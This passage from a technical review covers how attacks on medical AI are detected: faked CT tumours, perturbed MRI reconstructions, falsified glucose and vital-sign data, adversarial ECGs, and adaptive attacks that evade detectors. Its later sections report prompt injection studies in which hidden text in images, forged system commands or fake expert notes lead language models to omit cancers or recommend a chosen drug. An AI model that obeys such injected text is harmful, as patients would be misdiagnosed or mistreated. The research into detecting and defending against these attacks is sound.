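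They also report that the Mahalanobis distance was less accurate and raised more false alarms with every network. They don't give the figures, so it is unclear whether the difference was large. The noise test is at least simpler to install, because it needs no extra model or access to internal features, but it requires eight more predictions for each image.

### Tumours added to and removed from scans

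Noise would have little effect on a convincing false tumour. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that convincing ones can be made with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so that the first learns to make better fakes. The researchers trained one such system to fill a gap in a chest CT scan with a cancerous nodule, and another to fill it with healthy tissue. In a penetration test, they intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network.

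Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, examined 80 complete scans without knowing that any had been altered. The researchers had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30. Half of the 20 unaltered scans showed cancer.

The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and found no cancer in 81 of their 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They did well on the unaltered scans, so the errors were not due to carelessness. Only one radiologist reported anything abnormal about the images, having noticed some noise where a tumour had been. A prize-winning screening model reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and in only four of the 30 scans with tumours removed.

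The radiologists then examined 20 more scans, knowing about the attack. Added tumours still fooled them in 60% or 70% of cases, and removals in 87% or 90% (the paper gives two sets of figures). They also called some genuine findings fake. With so many mistakes in both directions, Mirsky and colleagues think a radiologist might not report a suspicion at all.

Cruder edits were much easier to spot. When the researchers pasted a tumour from another patient into a scan without adapting it to the surroundings, one of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also labelled three of ten genuine scans as fake. The pasted tumours cut through airways and had a different noise texture from the tissue around them.

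### Looking for traces of the editing

Machine-generated tissue can fit the anatomy but still differ from the rest of the scan in fine texture, which comes partly from the scanner. A detector can learn to recognise this difference, but the altered region may be a tiny part of a scan with hundreds of slices, and each kind of generator leaves its own traces.

Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, designed a detector for both problems. It works in four steps:

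1. Cut each slice into overlapping patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and use a neural network to turn each patch into a list of features $h_n$.
2. Give each patch a learned score $a_n$, convert the scores into weights $\alpha_n=e^{a_n}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$, and combine the patches into a summary of the slice, $\sum_n\alpha_n h_n$.
3. Weight and combine the summaries of 32 neighbouring slices in the same way.
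4. Calculate the probability that this block contains an alteration. For a longer scan, take the highest probability of any block.

With three patches that score 0, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the suspicious patch dominates the summary. In a plain average it would count for only a third, and for far less in a real slice, which has many more patches. The average AUC on unfamiliar generators rose from 0.75 with plain averages at both levels to 0.87 with learned weights, in versions of the detector that had no information about each slice's position in the scan. The weights also form a map of where the detector found its evidence, which a radiologist can check.

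The table gives the AUC for the detector when trained on scans altered by one generator and tested on scans altered by the others. Pix2pix, CycleGAN and CT-GAN are generative adversarial networks, while a diffusion model builds up an image by gradually removing noise.

| Trained on | Tested on pix2pix | Tested on CycleGAN | Tested on diffusion model | Tested on CT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2pix | – | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
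| CycleGAN | 0.97 | – | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Diffusion model | 0.99 | 0.90 | – | 0.91 |
| CT-GAN | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | – |

The average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier detector tested. An AUC of 0.92 still means that, given a random pair of one altered and one unaltered scan, the detector rates the unaltered scan as more suspicious 8% of the time. Scoring each scan by the highest probability of any block probably also causes more false alarms on long scans, because they have more blocks.

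The strongest point on the map fell inside the altered region in 71% of cases. Combining the patches with self-attention instead gave a slightly higher AUC of 0.94, but the strongest point then fell inside the altered region in only 6% of cases. A hospital that wanted its radiologists to check each alarm would do better with the version that had the slightly lower AUC.

Some of the detector's success may depend on where the alterations were. Giving it the position of each slice raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.92, and Pontorno and colleagues think this is because certain levels of the chest are more prone to particular manipulations. Using position could be a disadvantage if attackers put tumours in different places from those in the training data.

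Tumours digitally removed from a scan can be harder to find than added ones. Pontorno and colleagues describe an earlier method that needs no examples of tampering. It uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a scan and looks for areas where the reconstruction has unusual errors. The method works well on added tumours but has trouble with removals, because the filled-in tissue is statistically close to healthy tissue.

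### New generators, new scanners

Other recent work covers more kinds of images and editing tools. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) introduced a dataset covering six types of medical image and twelve generators, along with a detector that was more accurate than human experts. *CTForensics* (2026) contains 75,990 CT images and covers ten generators, but it treats each slice separately and leaves whole scans to later work. A convincing false tumour has to be consistent from one slice to the next, so checking slices separately misses any inconsistencies between them.

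*MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) focuses on editing programs that add or remove a lesion in response to a written request. With these programs, an attacker no longer has to train a generator for each disease, as the CT-GAN researchers did for lung cancer. The data set covers 19 diseases and records where each edit is. It also includes reasoning based on doctors' guidelines for inspecting images, so that a detector can learn to give evidence for its verdict.

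A new scanner could be as much of a problem for a detector as a new generator. Scanners differ in noise and sharpness, which a tampering detector examines. A detector trained only on scans from one manufacturer's machines might treat another manufacturer's normal texture as a sign of editing. All the scans in the *HexMIL* experiments came from a single public collection, LIDC-IDRI, and Pontorno and colleagues leave tests across hospitals and scanner settings to future work. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how the detector would perform after a hospital replaced its CT scanner.

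*The K-Space Signature* (2026) uses a test design better suited to this question. Its data include 1,200 genuine brain MRI scans from GE, Philips and Siemens machines, along with synthetic scans from several generators. Each test leaves one manufacturer out of the training data. The researchers also set aside 120 genuine scans from scanner models not used in training, which helps show whether an unfamiliar machine alone can cause a false alarm. However, the fakes are entire synthetic scans, and an edit to a small part of a genuine scan could be harder to detect.

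### When the reconstruction invents the detail

An MRI scanner does not record an image directly. It measures spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly coarse and fine patterns appear in the body, and software turns them into a picture. A complete set of measurements would take several hours, so scanners collect only part of it. In simplified form, the measurements are

$$y=\Phi x+e$$

where $x$ is the true image, $\Phi$ describes the measuring process and $e$ is noise. There are fewer measurements than pixels, so many images fit the data. Total variation, a classical method, chooses one by minimising

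$$\tfrac12\lVert y-\Phi x\rVert^2+\lambda R(x)$$

The first part keeps the image consistent with the measurements. The second, $R(x)$, penalises variation between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A neural network can fill in the gaps using patterns learned from earlier scans. The resulting image often looks better, but it can also contain details that were never in the patient.

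In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) perturbed the raw data from knee and brain scans so that two widely used networks would draw a short white line in the middle of the image. A basic conversion of the raw data into a picture looked practically the same with and without the perturbation, but the networks' reconstructions were clearly different. The distortions often extended well beyond the line, and some looked like extra folds in the surface of the brain.

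This attack begins with an adversarial perturbation, but the result resembles content tampering because the false detail is already part of the image when it reaches the archive. A detector that looks for traces of a generator may not help, because the network that produced the false detail also reconstructed the genuine scans.

The researchers tried to detect the false detail by comparing each network's image with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data. They measured the difference in three standard ways, including the average pixel error and an index of structural similarity. The values for perturbed and unperturbed scans overlapped almost completely, although the attack had not been designed to pass this check. One likely reason is that the two kinds of reconstruction normally differ slightly throughout the image, so a small false line adds very little to the total difference.

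It is also unclear how reliable the classical reconstruction is as a reference. Buğday and colleagues expect classical methods to be stable, but they cite one study in which perturbations designed for these methods also worked on them. They also suggest that ordinary noise might cause similar errors without an attacker. Their experiment does not measure how often this would happen, because they searched for harmful perturbations, which random noise would rarely match.

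The researchers chose not to train a neural network to detect the perturbed data. Earlier detectors of this kind had failed once attackers took them into account, and the researchers thought a good result would only create "a false sense of security". They would prefer a detector mathematically guaranteed to work even against the worst possible perturbation. No satisfactory general method exists, but the equations of MRI reconstruction may make the problem easier than it is for images in general.

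## How are altered vital signs, patient records and clinical text detected?

Suppose a person with diabetes has a normal glucose level of 90 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), and an attacker changes the reading to 210 on its way from the sensor to the phone. The forecasting model predicts high glucose, and the app suggests an insulin dose the patient doesn't need. If the patient approves it, their glucose could fall low enough to cause a coma or death.

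A range check, which rejects readings outside fixed limits, would accept a false glucose reading of 210 because people with diabetes often reach that level after a meal. The highest genuine reading in one data set of 12 patients is 499. A limit of 180 would catch the false reading but also reject genuine high readings, which may call for insulin.

*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this attack on some of those patients. When patients were fasting, false readings of 125 to 499 made the model predict high glucose for every normal reading in some patients, but for only 67% of normal readings in others. After a meal, with false readings of 180 or more, the share ranged from 44% to 98%.

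### Scores for a series of readings

A detector can improve on a range check by analyzing several signals together and tracking how they change over time. It can then detect, for example, a jump in glucose from 90 to 210 in five minutes.

A nearest-neighbour detector treats each reading, along with any related values, as a point. Its score is the distance to the $k$-th closest point in the training data, $x_{(k)}$:

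$$s(x)=\lVert x-x_{(k)}\rVert$$

Suppose each point consists of a glucose level and the change since the previous reading. A genuine 210 that follows 205 is the point (210, 5), which probably has many close neighbours. The false reading is (210, 120). If its seventh-closest neighbour is (205, 15), its score is the distance between those two points, about 105.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data. In its common form, the score is

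$$s(x)=\rho-\sum_i \alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

where the $x_i$ are training points, the weights $\alpha_i$ and the level $\rho$ come from training, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Close to the normal data the sum is large and the score is negative. Far away the sum shrinks towards zero, the score becomes positive, and the detector flags the reading.

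Reconstruction-error detectors use a neural network that compresses a window of readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. A network trained on normal data should rebuild normal windows well and unusual ones badly. For $T$ readings of each of $F$ signals, the score is the average squared error:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{TF}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{F}(x_{tj}-\hat{x}_{tj})^2$$

In a window of ten glucose readings, a false reading of 210 that the network rebuilds as 95 adds 1,322 to the score, whereas an error of 5 adds 2.5. The MAD-GAN detector combines the reconstruction error with the output of a second network trained to tell real sequences from generated ones.

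All of these scores depend on the training data. If high readings are common in that data, a false high reading has close neighbours, falls inside the boundary and is easy to reconstruct.

### Training on patients who are harder to attack

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues found this problem in a nearest-neighbour detector trained on all 12 patients. It missed many false readings for one patient whose glucose often exceeded 130 without an attack, and fewer for a patient whose readings were mostly normal. ROAST therefore leaves some patients out of the detector's training data:

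1. Simulate an attack on each patient's data. At each time, calculate the impact $R(t)=S\,(x'_t-x_t)^2$, where $x_t$ is the true value, $x'_t$ is the false one and $S$ is a weight for how strongly that signal is associated with the outcome the model predicts.
2. Divide the patients into two groups according to how the impact changes over time.
3. Keep the group with the lower typical impact, which Elnawawy and colleagues call less vulnerable. The word refers to the attack and not to the patient's health.
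4. Train the detector on unaltered data from this group, together with an equal amount of simulated attack data from the same patients.

The last step, outlier exposure, is meant to limit false alarms. A detector trained only on data from very regular patients would treat too narrow a range of data as normal, and the attack examples widen that range somewhat.

The experiments used the glucose data and two sets of hospital records. The last column gives the largest improvement in detection rate under the black-box attack, compared with training on unaltered data from all patients.

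| Model's task | False values | Patients kept for training | Largest relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict glucose | Glucose of 125–499 or 180–499 mg/dL | 3 of 12 | 27.8%, nearest neighbour |
| Predict death in intensive care | Pacemaker rate of 150–200 beats a minute | 889 of 13,000 | 89.8%, one-class SVM |
| Predict sepsis | Heart rate of 120–140 beats a minute | 11,299 of 40,336 | 3.1%, one-class SVM |

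The average gain over three detectors and three data sets was 16.2% for the black-box attack and 3.93% for a white-box attack. These gains are relative, so a 16.2% gain would raise a detection rate of 60% to about 70%.

The black-box average also depends heavily on the 89.8% gain for pacemaker rates. The other eight results average about 7%. The highest genuine pacemaker rate in that data set was 130 and the false ones started at 150, so a simple rule that flagged anything above 130 would have caught them all.

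Choosing the right patients seemed to help. The selected group gave higher detection rates than a random group of the same size or all patients with outlier exposure. The exception was a stepwise white-box attack, for which ROAST detected 62% and training on all patients with outlier exposure detected 65%. The selection worked almost as well when the simulated attack differed from the real one, with an average detection rate of 71%, compared with 73% when they matched.

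The nearest-neighbour detector's precision fell by 5% in relative terms on the glucose data under the black-box attack. Under the white-box attack, it fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so about three in five alarms were false. Precision for the one-class SVM and MAD-GAN stayed the same or improved.

These tests are a poor guide to how many false alarms a hospital would get. For most of the detectors, the settings put the threshold near the median score in the training data. Such a detector, if trained only on unaltered readings, would flag about half of them. No hospital could use that threshold, but Elnawawy and colleagues kept the settings fixed to isolate the effect of the training data, which is reasonable for a comparison.

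The choice of detector seems to have mattered more than the choice of patients. In the 2025 study, MAD-GAN missed no attacks on the glucose data, whether it was trained on all 12 patients or only three. In the white-box test in *ROAST*, its precision was 0.9996 with either training set. The main benefit of ROAST for MAD-GAN was to cut training time on the glucose data from 29 minutes to 7, but the attack simulation took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all 12.

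The attacker changed only one signal in each data set and, as mentioned earlier, did not know that a detector existed.

### Why very ill patients resemble attacks

A heart rate of 135 may be a sign of sepsis or one of the false values in the sepsis experiment. If the detector accepts the reading, it may miss an attack, but flagging it may delay a warning about a patient who needs urgent treatment.

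The modified Z-score, described earlier, marked many genuine values in *ROAST* as outliers. In the mortality data, it marked an average of 6.3% of a patient's values, but 23% for at least five patients. The interquartile rule, which marks values far outside the middle half of the data, marked much smaller shares on average, such as 3.2% instead of 11.9% in the glucose data. But the most unusual patients had many values marked under both rules. In the sepsis data, the highest share for any patient was 35% under the interquartile rule, almost as high as under the modified Z-score.

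ROAST leaves the more vulnerable patients out of training, which could make it protect them less well. Elnawawy and colleagues tested this across all three data sets, four attacks and five detectors. With ROAST, the average detection rate was 0.72 for the less vulnerable patients and 0.71 for the more vulnerable ones. With ordinary training, the rate for the more vulnerable patients was 0.65.

This is encouraging, but it covers only missed attacks. Elnawawy and colleagues do not report false alarms separately for the two groups, and these may well be less equal. They attribute the nearest-neighbour detector's lower precision on the glucose data to extra false alarms for patients left out of training. Those patients tended to have more abnormal readings, so the people with the least stable glucose might also get the most false alarms.

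A patient's normal values can also change with treatment or recovery. The experiments used the first 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. This split covers short-term changes, but the records were too short to test longer-term changes properly.

### Insulin doses

An attacker could also falsify the insulin dose. Many glucose models use past doses as an input, so a false dose record could distort later predictions. Changing the dose sent to the pump could harm the patient directly. In a 2022 study cited by Elnawawy and colleagues, Levy-Loboda and co-workers designed a dose attack tailored to the individual patient and a detector for it based on patterns over time intervals.

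One pattern a detector might use is that glucose falls for two hours after a large insulin dose. If the log shows a large dose but glucose keeps rising, the record of the dose may be false, although a meal the patient forgot to enter could produce the same readings. If an attacker delivers too much insulin, glucose will fall as expected, so the detector also has to check whether the dose suited the situation. Checking glucose readings alone would not reveal this attack, because every reading could be genuine.

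### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) studied adversarial perturbations of these recordings. They mention insurance fraud as a possible motive, since an altered recording could lead a model to support a more profitable diagnosis.

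Ordinary stepwise attacks leave square edges in an ECG trace that a heart would not produce, but Wiedeman and Wang also used a smoothed attack that leaves none.

Their detector relies on disagreement. Several neural networks diagnose the same recording, and the uncertainty score is

$$I(x)=H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\right)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k(x))$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the list of probabilities from network $k$. The entropy $H$ is zero when a network is certain and highest when it considers every diagnosis equally likely. If two networks each give two diagnoses a probability of 50%, the score is zero, because they agree that the recording is ambiguous. If each is certain of a different diagnosis, the score is 0.69. A hospital could send recordings with high scores to a clinician.

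Networks trained the same way tend to share weaknesses, so one perturbation can push them all towards the same wrong diagnosis. To prevent this, Wiedeman and Wang trained the networks to use different features and gave them different frequency bands of the recording.

They compared this diversified group with one given adversarial training, which makes the downstream model more resistant to altered inputs but does not detect them. The table shows results for a smoothed attack of moderate strength. The last column gives the average over all thresholds.

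| Recordings | Group of networks | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Wrong diagnoses marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Ordinary | 83.8% | 3.3% | 17% |
| One channel | Diversified | 85.6% | 3.9% | 67% |
| One channel | Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 59.2% | 23% |
| 12 channels | Ordinary | 80.3% | 7.5% | 31% |
| 12 channels | Diversified | 80.3% | 5.6% | 69% |
| 12 channels | Adversarially trained | 58.4% | 21.8% | 66% |

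The diversified networks misdiagnosed nearly every attacked recording, but about two-thirds of those errors would have gone to a clinician. With one channel, adversarial training kept more than half of the diagnoses correct but rarely marked the wrong ones as uncertain. With 12 channels, it also lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by more than 20 percentage points.

Diversification also increased false alarms. Wiedeman and Wang do not report a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, but an average can be estimated from their figures. On unaltered 12-channel recordings, the ordinary group of networks marked about 8% as uncertain despite diagnosing them correctly, compared with about 16% for the diversified group. Clinicians using the diversified group would therefore have about twice as many unnecessary reviews.

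### Instructions hidden in notes and images

Large language models (LLMs) can summarise a patient's record or suggest a treatment. The model receives the clinician's request and the record as text, and has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text to the record to change the model's output, such as an instruction to leave out a diagnosis. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can also follow instructions written in an image, even if the writing is too faint or small for a person to notice.

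Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT scans, endoscopy images and photographs of skin. They made 594 attempts to get four models from 2024 to overlook the tumour. The models missed 17–41% of the tumours without an attack and 57–92% with one. For GPT-4o, the miss rate rose from 22% to 89%.

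Faint or tiny text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was less effective on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus had a miss rate of 14% with faint text, compared with 69% with obvious text.

The researchers then asked a second copy of each model to look for malicious content in the image and correct the first answer if necessary. This did not reliably stop the attacks. The one clear success was a form of hardening, in which telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ethically cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 28%. The study gives no false-alarm rate. Because every image contained a tumour, it could not measure how often the defences would cause a healthy patient to be misdiagnosed.

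All four models are now old, but the detection studies below found newer models that still followed injected text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) examines the same kind of attack in surgery.

### Reading the model's internal state

A summary that leaves out a cancer diagnosis can look perfectly normal to someone who hasn't read the record. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, therefore looked for signs of the injection inside the model. Their method has three steps:

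1. The clinical model reads the record and writes an answer.
2. A second model translates the clinical model's internal activity into short descriptions in plain language, one for each word or part of a word in the answer.
3. A third model reads these descriptions and decides whether they suggest a hidden instruction. It never sees the record, so the injected text cannot mislead it directly.

The method was tested on real clinical data, consisting of 50 anonymised hospital discharge summaries and 19 medical images. Some of the injected instructions were to leave out diagnoses, and others were to recommend a particular drug. They were written as either a fake style guide or a forged system command, which imitates the markers around the operator's own instructions. The table gives the share of cases flagged from the internal descriptions, then the share flagged from the answer alone.

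| Aim of the injection | Form | Discharge summaries | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses | Style guide | 98% / 4% | 95% / 21% |
| Omit diagnoses | Forged command | 90% / 2% | 79% / 32% |
| Omit diagnoses | None (false alarms) | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Recommend a drug | Style guide | 78% / 24% | 95% / 53% |
| Recommend a drug | Forged command | 14% / 0% | 79% / 21% |
| Recommend a drug | None (false alarms) | 2% / 4% | 5% / 5% |

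Two physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of those with missing diagnoses, so a poor automatic check does not fully explain the low detection rates when only the answer is checked.

The 14% is the most worrying result because the most effective version of the drug attack was also the hardest to detect. This version, a forged command in a discharge summary, made the model recommend the chosen drug in all 50 cases. On another model, Llama 3.3, the method flagged 12% of these attacks and 12% of unaltered summaries, which is no better than chance.

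The false-alarm rates are low but imprecise, because one false alarm in 50 summaries is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The third model's instructions described the kinds of attack in the test. Hauke and colleagues did not try attacks designed to evade the method.

The check analyses the clinical model's answer, so it cannot keep a manipulated record from reaching the model, but it could stop the answer before a clinician sees it. It is also slow, because the second model has to write a description for every piece of the answer. Hauke and colleagues cite a simpler detector, PIShield, which examines the internal activity directly, without needing an answer. Its false-alarm rate averaged 0.5% and its miss rate averaged 1.4%, but they give no separate figures for clinical text.

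### Perturbed images in vision-language models

An attacker can also mislead a vision-language model with an adversarial perturbation that contains no readable words. To detect this, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* adds a small network that represents the model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The detector counts how many attack-associated features are active, and sets its threshold so that it should flag 2% of unaltered images.

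*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports that the best version of its detector caught 91–92% of attacks on medical images. The precision figures imply that it also flagged about 2–5% of unaltered images. When the researchers chose the features and threshold on general images instead, it caught 91–97% of attacks on medical images and flagged about 2–13% of unaltered ones. A simpler detector compared the model's internal activity with averages for normal and attacked images. After the same change, it caught every attack but also flagged 43–67% of unaltered medical images.

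The researchers also tried the small network's reconstruction error as a score, but it was almost the same for altered and unaltered images. A perturbation can therefore activate unusual features even when the network reconstructs the activity about as well as usual.

### Notes that read like a doctor's opinion

Many detectors for injected text look for instructions, but a false note can influence a model without containing any. For example, the note might state that a panel of specialists has reviewed the case and recommends reassurance, and genuine records contain many notes like this.

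*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested three existing detectors on 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. The attacks targeted MDAgents, a system in which one or more LLM agents analyse a case, and the study ran it on two different models. Each attack added a passage that either instructed the model to choose a wrong answer or tried to persuade it to. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that switched to the attacker's choice.

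| Defence | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Checking opinions against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel did not change accuracy on unaltered questions. The system does not answer questions they flag, so false alarms would have lowered accuracy, and there were probably few or none. However, both detectors missed attacks. Even with the best existing defence against it, a note citing expert consensus succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

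Discussion among several agents did not reliably help, because they all read the same altered record. In teams of Llama agents, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds of cases with one.

The last row of the table is a method that Sakib and colleagues developed after noticing something odd. When they showed a model the false note separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected it in 84–89% of the cases in which it had previously followed it. Their method turns this into a routine check:

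1. Separate the findings, such as symptoms and test results, from opinions, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. See whether any opinion in the record supports the system's answer. If none does, keep the answer.
3. Otherwise, check every opinion against the findings alone.
4. Remove the unsupported opinions and ask the system to decide again.

Accuracy on unaltered questions stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the undefended system. The method was less effective on free-text answers. Sakib and colleagues tested these with 582 cases from *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 clinical cases that includes injections in documents a model retrieves. The share of harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%.

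Exam questions separate findings from opinions more clearly than real patient records, which often mix the two in one sentence. The method also treats the findings as evidence, so if an attacker changed a potassium result or a heart rate instead of adding a note, the false value could make a wrong recommendation look well supported.

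## Do detectors still work when the attacker knows about them?

An attacker who knows about a detector has to mislead the downstream model and keep the detector's score below its threshold at the same time. If $f$ is a model that sorts inputs into classes, $s$ the detector's score and $\tau$ the threshold, the attacker needs a change $\delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad s(x+\delta)<\tau$$

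where $x$ is the true input and $y$ the correct output. The change usually also has to be small enough to escape notice.

An ordinary attack isn't designed to meet the condition on $s$. Suppose that 1,000 different perturbations would each make a model misread a scan, and that the detector would flag 990 of them. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector will probably use one of the 990, while one who does will look for one of the other ten. A test with the unaware attacker would give a detection rate of about 99%, even though the informed attacker might evade detection every time.

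Most of the image and patient-data detectors described so far, including those in *ROAST*, faced only ordinary attacks.

### Ten detectors that failed

By 2017, most attempts to make neural networks classify perturbed images correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detection as an easier goal. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated all ten. They used two public image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

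Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know about them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, a network that reads the model's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

Carlini and Wagner then designed an adaptive attack for each detector. The table shows four of the detectors. The last column compares the average perturbation the adaptive attack needed with the average needed without a detector.

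| Detector | Images | Ordinary attack | Perturbation needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" class in the model | Digits | 98.5% detected | 1.1 times as large |
| Network reading the model's inner layers | Photographs | 81% detected | 1.3 times as large |
| Blurring the image first | Digits | 80% of errors corrected | No larger |
| Random dropout | Photographs | 95% detected | 5 times as large |

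The detector runs the network about 30 times, each time with randomly chosen parts switched off (a technique called dropout), and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. It was the most effective of the ten detectors, but attackers could still evade it on photographs with changes invisible to people.

The dropout detector caught 60% of the perturbed images in the first adaptive attack against it, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the detector was fairly robust. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, unless the researchers made a serious effort to break it.

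Another detector worked on MNIST digits only because the images' borders are almost always blank and ordinary perturbations leave faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, whose images lack blank borders, it could not distinguish perturbed images from unaltered ones. Many medical scans also have blank borders, so a medical detector could depend on them too.

Kernel density, which had an AUC of 0.99 or more in the medical tests by Ma, Niu and colleagues, also gave very different results on the digits and CIFAR-10. On the digits, it detected ordinary attacks, and evading it required changes that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the perturbed image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, so the detector scored it as more normal.

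Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers attack their own detectors, use more than one data set and report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that the original tests of other defences had also been inadequate. Its attacks on those defences stayed within the limits under which the designers had claimed security.

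### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) argues in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that these failures reflect a more general difficulty, not just bad design in the early detectors.

His theorem compares two systems. One is a model with a detector. It is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts the unaltered image and classifies it correctly, and if it either flags or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$. The other is a classifier with no detector, which has to classify every altered version correctly. Tramèr proved that anyone who has a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can build from it a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works like this:

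1. Run the model and its detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the image, give the model's answer.
2. If the detector flags it, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Give the model's answer for that image, $x'$. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 8 grey levels and that an attacker has changed each pixel of a scan $x$ by at most 4. The search will always find something, because the original scan is within 4 levels of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image can't be far from the original:

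$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le 4+4=8$$

The detector is robust up to a distance of 8, so it must either flag $x'$ or let through a correct answer. It did not flag $x'$, so the answer is correct. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem is useful because researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors. A claim about a detector can be converted into a claim about a classifier and compared with the best one known. To make the conversion from published figures, Tramèr uses a cautious lower bound:

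$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{model's error rate})$$

One detector had a false-alarm rate of 20% and missed 19% of attacks on a model with an error rate of 5%. These figures imply that there is a classifier that is at least 56% accurate against attacks that change the input half as much. The best known classifier was 10% accurate against such attacks.

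Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows three of the 12, all based on scores also used in work on medical images. The limits apply either to the change in any single pixel or to the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Score | Images | Limit on the attack | Implied accuracy at half the limit | Best known classifier |
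|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 in total | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet (photographs) | 1.0 in total | at least 67% | 54% |

The attacks used to test these detectors were probably too weak, since most of the 14 papers had not tried an adaptive attack. The other explanation, that the detectors were an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, is much less likely. One paper that did try an adaptive attack claimed to detect most attacks on MNIST that changed an image by a total of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with a real image of an 8.

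### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof is impractical because it has to search every image within a given distance, which is computationally intractable for a neural network. A working detector could therefore exist even if nobody could build an equally good classifier that runs in a reasonable time. Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data.

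Detection keeps an advantage over classification because it can handle changes twice as large. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. One classifier is guaranteed to classify 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. A detector achieves almost the same rate, 37%, for changes of up to 8/255.

The theorem concerns the worst perturbation that exists, whether or not an attacker could find it. A detector that misses only perturbations that are very hard to find would not meet Tramèr's definition but might still be useful.

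The theorem also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the proof above uses. The usual measure for a patch, an altered block of neighbouring pixels, does not obey it. The theorem is about models that choose between classes, so it does not apply directly to demand forecasts or state estimation.

### Recent detectors

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) look for sudden changes inside the downstream model. They altered images harmlessly or with an attack and measured how much the difference from the original grew at each layer. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the growth exceeded its normal range at one or more layers for about 88% of attacked images, but for only 4% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, a single step between layers accounted for about 70% of the growth in an attacked image.

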